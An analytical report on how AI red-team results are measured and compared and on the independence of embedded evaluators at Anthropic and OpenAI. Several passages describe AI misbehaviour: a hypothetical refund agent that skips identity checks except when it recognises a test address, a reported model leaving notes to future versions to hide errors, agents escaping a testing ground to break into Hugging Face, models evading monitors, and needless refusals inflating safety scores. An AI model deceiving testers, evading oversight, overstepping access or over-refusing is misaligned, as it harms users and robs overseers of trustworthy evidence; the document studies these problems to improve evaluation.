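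False positives matter most when a system is fairly safe. One Microsoft scorer counts every reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, and its published figures imply a true positive rate of about 0.96 and a false positive rate of about 0.28. If those rates held for a system where 2 per cent of attacks actually succeed, the measured success rate would be about 29 per cent.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of judging errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, independently each time, then after 392 tries per goal it will have flagged at least one reply for 98 per cent of goals, even if the model never produces a harmful one. Some successes in tests with many tries may therefore be judging errors. Chouldechova and colleagues set these errors aside when they discuss repetition, so their figure of 0.83 could also include some.

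Judges make different mistakes with different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose jailbreaking study the paper cites, noticed that two of their judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, which rarely happened with other models. In their results, the choice of judge also decided which of two models looked safer. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 per cent, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave them 64 and 36 per cent.

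The type of attack can also affect how accurately a judge scores replies. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce incoherent replies, and other research found that common judges sometimes count such replies as successes. A nonsense attack could then appear stronger than a plainly worded one because the judge counted some of its failures as successes.

Even with a perfectly accurate judge, the measured success rate depends on how success is defined. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) scored one set of attacks on six models under two rules. Success rates were 97.6 to 100 per cent when partly usable answers counted as successes, but 66.7 to 78.6 per cent when only complete instructions counted.

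Because the shop judges success by its test ledger, its true positive rate should be close to 1 and its false positive rate close to 0 for every supplier. Frameworks for agents can use such records when an attack has to cause an action, and use language models to judge cases where the text itself is harmful.

### Prompts that break no rule

Many studies begin by sending harmful prompts without any jailbreak, to see how often a model complies. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 such prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of activity that AI companies' policies restrict. Models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of them, and with as many as 94 per cent in some categories. These rates could mean that the models are very unsafe, but Chouldechova and colleagues found another possible explanation when they read the prompts.

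One prompt in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the companies' policies don't prohibit on any reasonable reading. The team also compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Yet the original study reported an attack success rate above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's rules.

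Several prompts were questions about whether the model could do something, not instructions to do it. A model can answer that it is able to write campaign material without writing any. The shop's testers could make the same mistake by asking the agent, "Can you refund an order without a receipt?", because it could accurately answer "yes, in some cases" without losing the shop any money.

This reading rests on the team's judgement, and others might classify a few borderline prompts differently. But the team explained its verdict on each prompt, so readers can check them. The finding matters beyond this dataset because a model could improve its score on a test with harmless prompts by needlessly refusing to discuss dating apps or elections at all.

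Failure rates are also hard to compare across categories. If a model fails 40 per cent of prompts about adult content and 10 per cent of those about hate speech, the adult content prompts may have been more effective attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that sampling real users' harmful requests would make the comparison meaningful, at least as an estimate of how often each failure occurs in use. The shop could do this by building its test from last year's fraudulent claims, in their real proportions.

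### Two system cards side by side

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published at release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. Both cover prompt injections that Gray Swan collected in public contests. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker. The table lists five of the cards' tests.

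| Test | Attempts | Attacker | What the judge looks for | Safeguards outside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks | Each prompt scored separately | Attacker models; half the prompts come from one that OpenAI kept out of training | Refusal to give unsafe help | Off | Astra refused more often than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, long conversations | A chosen number, n; one unsafe answer loses | Adaptive attackers kept out of training | Whether a reply could meaningfully help with the harm | Off | Astra did better than earlier models |
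| OpenAI, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1,810 attacks from two rounds of contests | A harmful action by the agent | On for Astra | Astra 8.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1,130 attacks from one round | A harmful action by the agent | Off for Claude; unknown for others | Opus 5 2.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| Anthropic, Shade on coding tasks | 200 for each of 40 scenarios | Adaptive program that practised on the same scenarios with earlier models | A successful injection | Off, then on | Off: 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios. On: 0.18%, 4 scenarios |

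A buyer would be mistaken to compare Astra's 8.5 per cent with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent, even though both come from Gray Swan's benchmark and both allow 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's own figure is 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's card and 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's. The attacks differ, the safeguards may differ, and OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. Any of these could explain the seven-point difference.

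Scaling Astra's result by the ratio of Sol's two scores (20 ÷ 27) gives about 6.3 per cent. That is still higher than Opus 5's figure, even though Astra had safeguards on and Opus 5 did not. This is a reason to expect Opus 5 to do better in a direct test, but the calculation assumes that OpenAI's larger set of attacks was harder for Astra and Sol in the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

Comparisons within a card are more reliable. Anthropic gave Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the same attacks and the same number of attempts, without additional safeguards. The fall from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent is therefore good evidence that Opus 5 resists these particular attacks better. The comparison with Sol is less even because Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have added safeguards. But such safeguards would normally lower Sol's score, so they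 cannot explain why Opus 5 did better.

The size of that lead depends on the number of attempts. A single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time against Sol and 0.2 per cent against Opus 5, a ratio of about 15 to 1. With 15 attempts, the ratio was 10 to 1.

Anthropic also warns against comparing its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the others, because contestants had attacked that model when they devised the attacks. Attacks naturally work best on the systems people used to develop them. A similar bias may affect OpenAI's fixed jailbreaks, which came from attackers told to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI says this is why the older models do worse. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for Sol. If those tests also started from attacks that had worked on older models, part of the improvement comes from how OpenAI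 chose the attacks. The long conversations are better evidence, because their attackers differed considerably from the ones OpenAI used in training.

Two red-team results can have similar attack success rates but differ in how many scenarios those successes come from. In Anthropic's tests with Shade, 0.56 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded on coding tasks without safeguards, and 0.54 per cent succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all came from one of 14, so an engineer would have more weaknesses to investigate in the coding tests.

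The task can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. In a system with a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The shop should look for results from agents that read email and spend money, and treat a good coding score as weak evidence of how safely an agent would handle refunds.

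In another article, VentureBeat combines results from several tests of three models in one table. It lists the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.7 per cent after one attempt and zero after 200, but the zero comes from computer-use tests and the 4.7 per cent from a different test. The rate could not fall with more attempts in a single test, because further attempts cannot undo an earlier success. The table also includes an outside group's result for GPT-5.

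The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. A program checked the outcome of each one, which should make judging errors rare. But, as with the 300 failed emails to the refund agent, the true success rate could still be above zero, perhaps 2 per cent in this case. The result supports a claim of strong resistance to these attacks better than it supports the headline's claim that the problem may be solved.

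### Testing in several languages

Differences in language make red-team results harder to compare because they can change the prompt, the model's behaviour and the judge's accuracy at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks include between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that safety performance can get worse outside English. It is still unclear whether the model, the filters around it or both cause this decline.

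The Frontier Model Forum advises testing the model and the finished product separately. Suppose a shop tests its AI system with the email filter on, and attackers obtain improper refunds in 2 per cent of tests in English and 12 per cent in Telugu. When the shop repeats the tests with the filter off, the rates are 14 and 15 per cent. The model is about equally weak in both languages, but the filter stops most of the English attacks and few of the Telugu ones. Improving the filter for Telugu would therefore be a cheaper fix than retraining the model.

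Judges also need separate checks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its partners in other governments translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and compared the verdicts of language models with those of human experts. Their verdicts differed materially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A higher attack success rate in Telugu could therefore reflect a weaker tested model or a less accurate judge. The Forum recommends validating automated judges in each language and reporting results by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how much human raters disagreed.

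Results from an English test and its word-for-word translation may not be fairly comparable. Translated prompts can sound unnatural or change meaning, and they miss harms that have no English equivalent. Attackers may also mix languages in one message or write one language in another's script. The Forum wants native speakers with expertise in the risk to write and grade the tests, but few people have both skills.

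Chouldechova and colleagues propose that a fair comparison needs a shared definition of the harm, but the procedures may differ. In their example, testers of a system in Canada would need one definition of toxic speech and different tests for English and French. The shop could likewise define an improper refund once, then ask Telugu speakers to write examples of the frauds they would expect to see.

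The definition is harder to write for weapons and cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum says such tests should measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which depends on what the person can already find in their own language. An answer that adds little for an English speaker might add a great deal for someone whose language has few technical sources. The Forum's brief handles such details sensibly, but it sets no minimum accuracy for judges and reports no results for Forum members' models. A company could follow its advice and still use a judge that another company would reject.

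### What a shared standard can fix

Much of the confusion between system cards comes from missing or mismatched information, which a reporting standard could easily correct. Developers could publish success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts, both as a share of attempts and as a share of goals. They could state the model version, its settings and which safeguards were on. They could also identify the exact set of attacks and the models used to develop it. If both developers had run Gray Swan's benchmark with the same attacks on the same version of Sol, the gap between 27.0 and 20.0 per cent would have disappeared, or readers would have an explanation for it.

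Detailed logs also help make results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier work were not detailed enough to recalculate the scores. A standard could require testers to record every attempt and verdict, even if only an auditor may see the dangerous ones.

Different versions of a test would be easier to link if every team ran the same unchanged reference model alongside its own. A change in the reference model's score would show that the test had changed, but not how a harder test would affect every other model. A model that anyone can download works well as the reference because testers can keep an exact copy, while a model on a company's servers may change or disappear.

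Checking judges costs more. To estimate a false positive rate of about 5 per cent to within two percentage points, a team needs people to grade roughly 450 failed attacks for each system. It also needs a sample of successful attacks to estimate the true positive rate, and these may be scarce if the system is safe. A large developer can pay for this, but a shop with three candidate suppliers probably cannot, so industry could help by sharing sets of graded replies.

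Companies can share a testing standard and still disagree about what is harmful. OpenAI measures whether Astra's responses follow OpenAI's policies, while Anthropic tests Claude's answers to election questions against its own Usage Policy. Two models with identical scores could behave differently because their makers permit different things. Comparing their scores requires a third set of rules that both companies accept for the test. AILuminate's written standard provides such rules for chat models.

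A standard can require testers to describe the attackers they have in mind, even though it can't establish the true mix of future attacks. A buyer can then decide whether those attackers resemble the ones it expects. Anthropic points out that attackers in its adaptive tests have unusual advantages, because they can practise on the test scenarios and try many times without getting caught. A shop that suspends an account after three suspicious emails might care more about the score for three attempts than for 200.

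### Leaving room for discovery

Critics of fixed tests are right that a test loses value if it never changes. Developers can train their models to pass it, deliberately or by accident, and testers who must complete a long list of set attacks have less time to look for new ones. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt-injection tests for the same reason. High scores on an old test may reflect real progress, but they no longer help distinguish between models.

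Keeping prompts hidden, as AILuminate does, slows this decline but does not stop it, because a model can still learn the general pattern from similar public examples. The Frontier Model Forum adds that translated tests can leak indirectly, because a model trained on the English original may recognise the translation. It recommends protecting test sets and replacing them regularly.

Red teaming is also used to find new weaknesses, which ASR does not measure. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to tests that produce scores for comparison. A team that finds one new way to make the refund agent pay out has proved that the weakness exists, whatever the success rate. Asking that team to send the same 500 emails as everyone else would make its results easier to compare but might prevent it from finding the weakness.

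A framework can serve both purposes by combining a common core with open exploration. The core would fix the goals, attempts, judge and reporting rules, and testers would run it on every system under the same conditions. In the exploratory part, testers would choose their own targets and follow promising leads. They would report what they found, how they found it and how serious it was, but not an attack success rate. The number of flaws found depends as much on the testers' skill and hours as on the system, so a supplier with eleven reported flaws may have hired a better team than one with five.

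For the shop, testers might spend two days of a week-long test on 40 standard frauds and the other three on anything they think could work. If they find that the agent trusts forged messages from couriers, they would add several scenarios based on this to the next core. They would also keep some old scenarios, so the shop could tell whether a change in the score came from the agent or from the test.

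OpenAI already does something similar internally. It retested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. If companies shared the core, such results would be comparable between them, but every developer would also have the same target to train for. Attackers that developers have not trained against, like the ones OpenAI held back, can help show whether a better score reflects wider resistance. Models that recognise a test and behave differently would remain a problem in both parts.

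Companies may neglect exploration if buyers ask only for a score, which is also easier to advertise than a list of flaws. To protect time for exploration, a standard could require a minimum number of exploratory hours and a description of what the testers tried. Someone would also have to keep the core's hidden scenarios from the companies being tested, which is difficult if those companies' employees write the scenarios.

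## What makes a red team independent

An outside team could keep those scenarios secret, but it would still depend on the developer for access to the model, and often for money and permission to publish. Suppose the shop chooses and pays a security firm to attack its refund agent. The testers can read the agent's logs but not its written instructions, and they can question the engineer who built it but not the staff who answer complaints. The shop's lawyers read the report first. The firm also hopes to sell the shop a fraud filter. Each of these conditions could change the findings, even if every tester is honest.

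A red team's independence depends on six things: who selects the testers, who pays them, what they may see and when, whom they may interview, who edits the report, and what other business they have with the developer. A team can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got four days, according to KNKX's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio was free to publish and disclosed this itself, so it could evidently criticise the terms. But finding nothing in four days shows much less than finding nothing in 20, the minimum that evaluators often need according to their own standard.

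METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and chooses its own methods. However, it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power, and it acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because it has links to people who work at or invest in Anthropic.

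These ties do not show that METR has softened any finding, and testers without such ties are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told KNKX that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

### What evaluators and developers ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from an industry group of testing organisations. It concerns embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. More than 100 people signed the letter, which asks for at least five things:

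1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each developer works with several organisations that cover different risks, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
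4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Under these conditions a developer may still choose and pay its evaluators, though having several organisations makes it harder to rely on one sympathetic team. The letter includes protection from retaliation for evaluators but does not mention the employees who talk to them. Some signatories, such as the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, run testing organisations that would gain work from such access. Many others are academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

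An earlier standard from the same group, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations and lists questions about test conditions and the tester's conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure showed that it had received only four, but SecureBio had no power to make OpenAI wait for a longer evaluation.

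AI companies have described a more limited role for outside testers. *Third-Party Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in August 2025, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. Internal teams know their systems well, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh view. The Forum considers outside assessments most valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard, and in specialised or classified fields where the developer lacks data or expertise.

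These two views fit different uses of a test. If the shop wants help finding faults in its refund agent, it can reasonably choose the testers, limit their work and keep the report private. If it then shows the report to customers as proof that the agent is safe, the customers need to know that the shop did not steer the result. Most of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions matter for the second use.

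### Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work inside the company. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models.

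NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* report most of Anthropic's terms. For OpenAI, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project.

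| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose all three organisations | OpenAI chose all four, and approves each Transluce staff member |
| Payment | METR planned to use its own money; Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | METR: roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report | Selected models, records and evaluations, different for each assessor |
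| Duration | No end date reported for METR | Transluce: six weeks from early December. Apollo: four months |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest names |
| Editing | METR: no veto, but redactions in narrow categories. SecureBio: needs approval to publish | Transluce and Apollo write their own reports, but OpenAI may ask for redactions |
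| Other business | Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the closest to the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, but no other evaluator has them. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier run narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

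SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing an unfavourable review. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review.

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Faculty, its specialist AI business, will red-team Anthropic's models, and Anthropic funds the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture already works with a different part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's tools, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. KNKX noted that neither company's press release addressed this conflict. Accenture also plans to assess other developers, which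 would make it less dependent on Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but says the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and set the limits on what it could see. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and METR agreed to assess OpenAI a month later. To reduce the risk of leaks, the six METR employees work separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

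### Redactions and approved interviewees

METR and Transluce both control their own conclusions, and both are allowed to tell readers when a redaction matters. But Anthropic can remove material from METR's work only if it falls within a narrow set of categories fixed in advance, while OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor sees.

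Transluce must also leave out of its public report all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. If that model deceived its testers, the public would not learn about it from the report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because Transluce will send it the full findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to that committee. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, which should make any pattern of refusals visible.

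Apollo's agreement has an extra rule about conversations with employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of it. For example, if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system stopped working for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence, such as a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

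This rule would prevent Apollo from publishing an engineer's mistaken memory as fact. It also gives OpenAI the most control over information that nobody wrote down, which may include why managers ignored a warning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may still refuse to share data on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a refusal is justified or just an excuse.

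OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This was one of seven principles it issued in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that others could exploit, such as a new jailbreak, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company skipped a test, since publishing that would give attackers little help.

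Unlike the other three assessments, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training and help to debug them, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a sale at that price could still affect how it treats OpenAI. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weaker evidence for outsiders than an assessment by a team with no such relationship.

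Developers can vary the terms this much because evaluators have little power to refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told KNKX that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations. But the terms can improve under pressure. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. NDTV reports that a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

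### Altman's pledge

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Critics say the November programme gives them much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors have very narrow areas to examine, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

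Slack messages could be more informative than an interview because they show what people knew when they made a decision, rather than how an employee explains it afterwards. But they may contain personal information and details of unrelated products, so a search limited to one incident or training run would be easier to justify than general access.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and gave METR a narrower task than METR had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged the narrower task in a footnote. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.

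OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they examine.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce, which took part in the programme, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. A shortage of suitable evaluators is also hard to blame, because METR has roughly employee-level access at Anthropic and a much narrower agreement at OpenAI. OpenAI's point about standards is only partly true. AEF-1 and the September letter already existed, but neither is a formal standard, and Transluce, whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, accepted terms that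 fall short of the letter.

The programme still goes further than OpenAI's earlier external testing. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams, starting with GPT-4, applied their own methods to early versions of models before release. The new assessors can also see material such as training data, monitoring records or raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Transluce expects a broader assessment to follow in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of partners but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment, which seems fair.

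### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to employees is useful only if they feel able to talk. On 8 October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, an inquiry that METR also took part in.

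Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

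OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not describe the violations. OpenAI also said that it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and was still committed to outside evaluators.

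The public evidence does not settle who is right. An employee who works with evaluators could break a reasonable confidentiality rule, and a company could use such a rule as a pretext for dismissal. OpenAI may have legal or security reasons for withholding details, but without those details, its remaining staff cannot easily tell which conversations are safe. The three researchers warned in their letter that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, this fear harms future evaluations regardless of why OpenAI dismissed the three.

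A written rule could help by listing what employees may share with an approved evaluator, naming someone who can answer their questions quickly, and protecting anyone who follows that person's advice. Evaluators could also ask to interview staff without a manager present. METR proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced its programme.

Korbak later called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. His dispute with the company may bias his view of its motives. But he had worked with outside investigators from within OpenAI, and his argument that auditors need employee-level access does not depend on those motives. He said a team hired for a specific job cannot fulfil the purpose of an embedded audit. Such a team would probably miss a problem outside its assigned area.

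### Why testing the final model may be too late

Much outside testing happens shortly before a model's release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told KNKX that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. More time would help, but Apollo argues that testers would still miss some problems however long they spent with the finished model.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal workings, because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and change its behaviour. Apollo warns that a model with this ability and a capacity for deception could appear harmless during evaluations and act differently after release. Its good behaviour in testing would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has also warned that models are becoming too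 aware of their situation for researchers to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

Suppose a developer trains the refund agent with rewards for closing claims quickly. An early version starts to skip identity checks, except when an email comes from an address the developer uses for tests, and it mentions that address in its written reasoning. After further training, the agent no longer mentions the address but still skips checks on other emails. Someone who tests the finished agent from the same address will see it carry out every check. An evaluator with access to earlier versions, their reasoning and the rewards could find out when the agent began skipping checks and what encouraged it to do so.

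Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this approach by examining four claims:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls.
- Demanding evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim affects how far the others can be trusted. If a model can plan to evade controls without leaving recognisable reasoning, a clean record from internal use may mean only that nobody noticed the evasion. The assessment therefore has to include checking the monitors.

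Some evidence suggests that training records reveal problems of this kind. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Because OpenAI found this in its own model, the example shows the value of examining training more than the value of outside testers.

Apollo Research gives two further reasons to use outside reviewers. They can confirm a developer's claim after seeing sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. They can also study several companies' models to build expertise in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn, and that pooling expertise works only if many developers allow such reviews. Apollo would benefit if they did,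 since it sells or supplies such expertise.

Timing also matters because models can cause harm before they are released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a testing ground, so a check at release would have come too late to protect the victim. Tests of the final product are still necessary because customers use that version, with its filters and tools. Those tests would probably be more useful than a study of training for the shop, whose main worry is customers who lie about broken kettles. Apollo's argument applies most strongly to models capable enough to deceive their testers.

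### Lessons from pollution audits in Gujarat

Both programmes let the developer choose its evaluators. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a company loses that choice. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high readings risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they divided 473 plants at random into two groups for two years. In one group, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

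- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

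In the experiment, auditors measuring the same kind of pollution reported much more honestly when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

AI developers also choose their evaluators, but the likely distortions are different. The documented problems are short deadlines, narrow tasks and limits on publication. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, as Gujarat's auditors did. A developer could still give a randomly chosen team only four days to test a model, so the reform would need to set the terms of access as well as how testers are chosen.

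Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified people. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Far fewer will have the skills for any one subject, such as biological weapons. But random assignment from even a small pool could weaken the incentive to please a developer. If three organisations can do a test and a draw decides which one does, a lenient report does not improve anyone's chance of the next job. Capacity is the more serious difficulty, because all three may be busy when several companies release models in the same month.

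Drawing evaluators at random from a pool would lose its purpose if a developer could reject anyone drawn. OpenAI already has the right to approve each member of Transluce's team, on grounds that include security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These concerns are legitimate when outsiders see a company's valuable secrets. A government body or another third party could screen evaluators before they entered the pool, so that a developer would have to prove a specific conflict to exclude one.

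Central payment would be easier to adopt because it works with any number of evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and a separate body could hire the testers. Anthropic has said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", though it currently pays Accenture itself. METR and Transluce avoid the conflict of interest by taking no fee, but how much they can test then depends on money from elsewhere.

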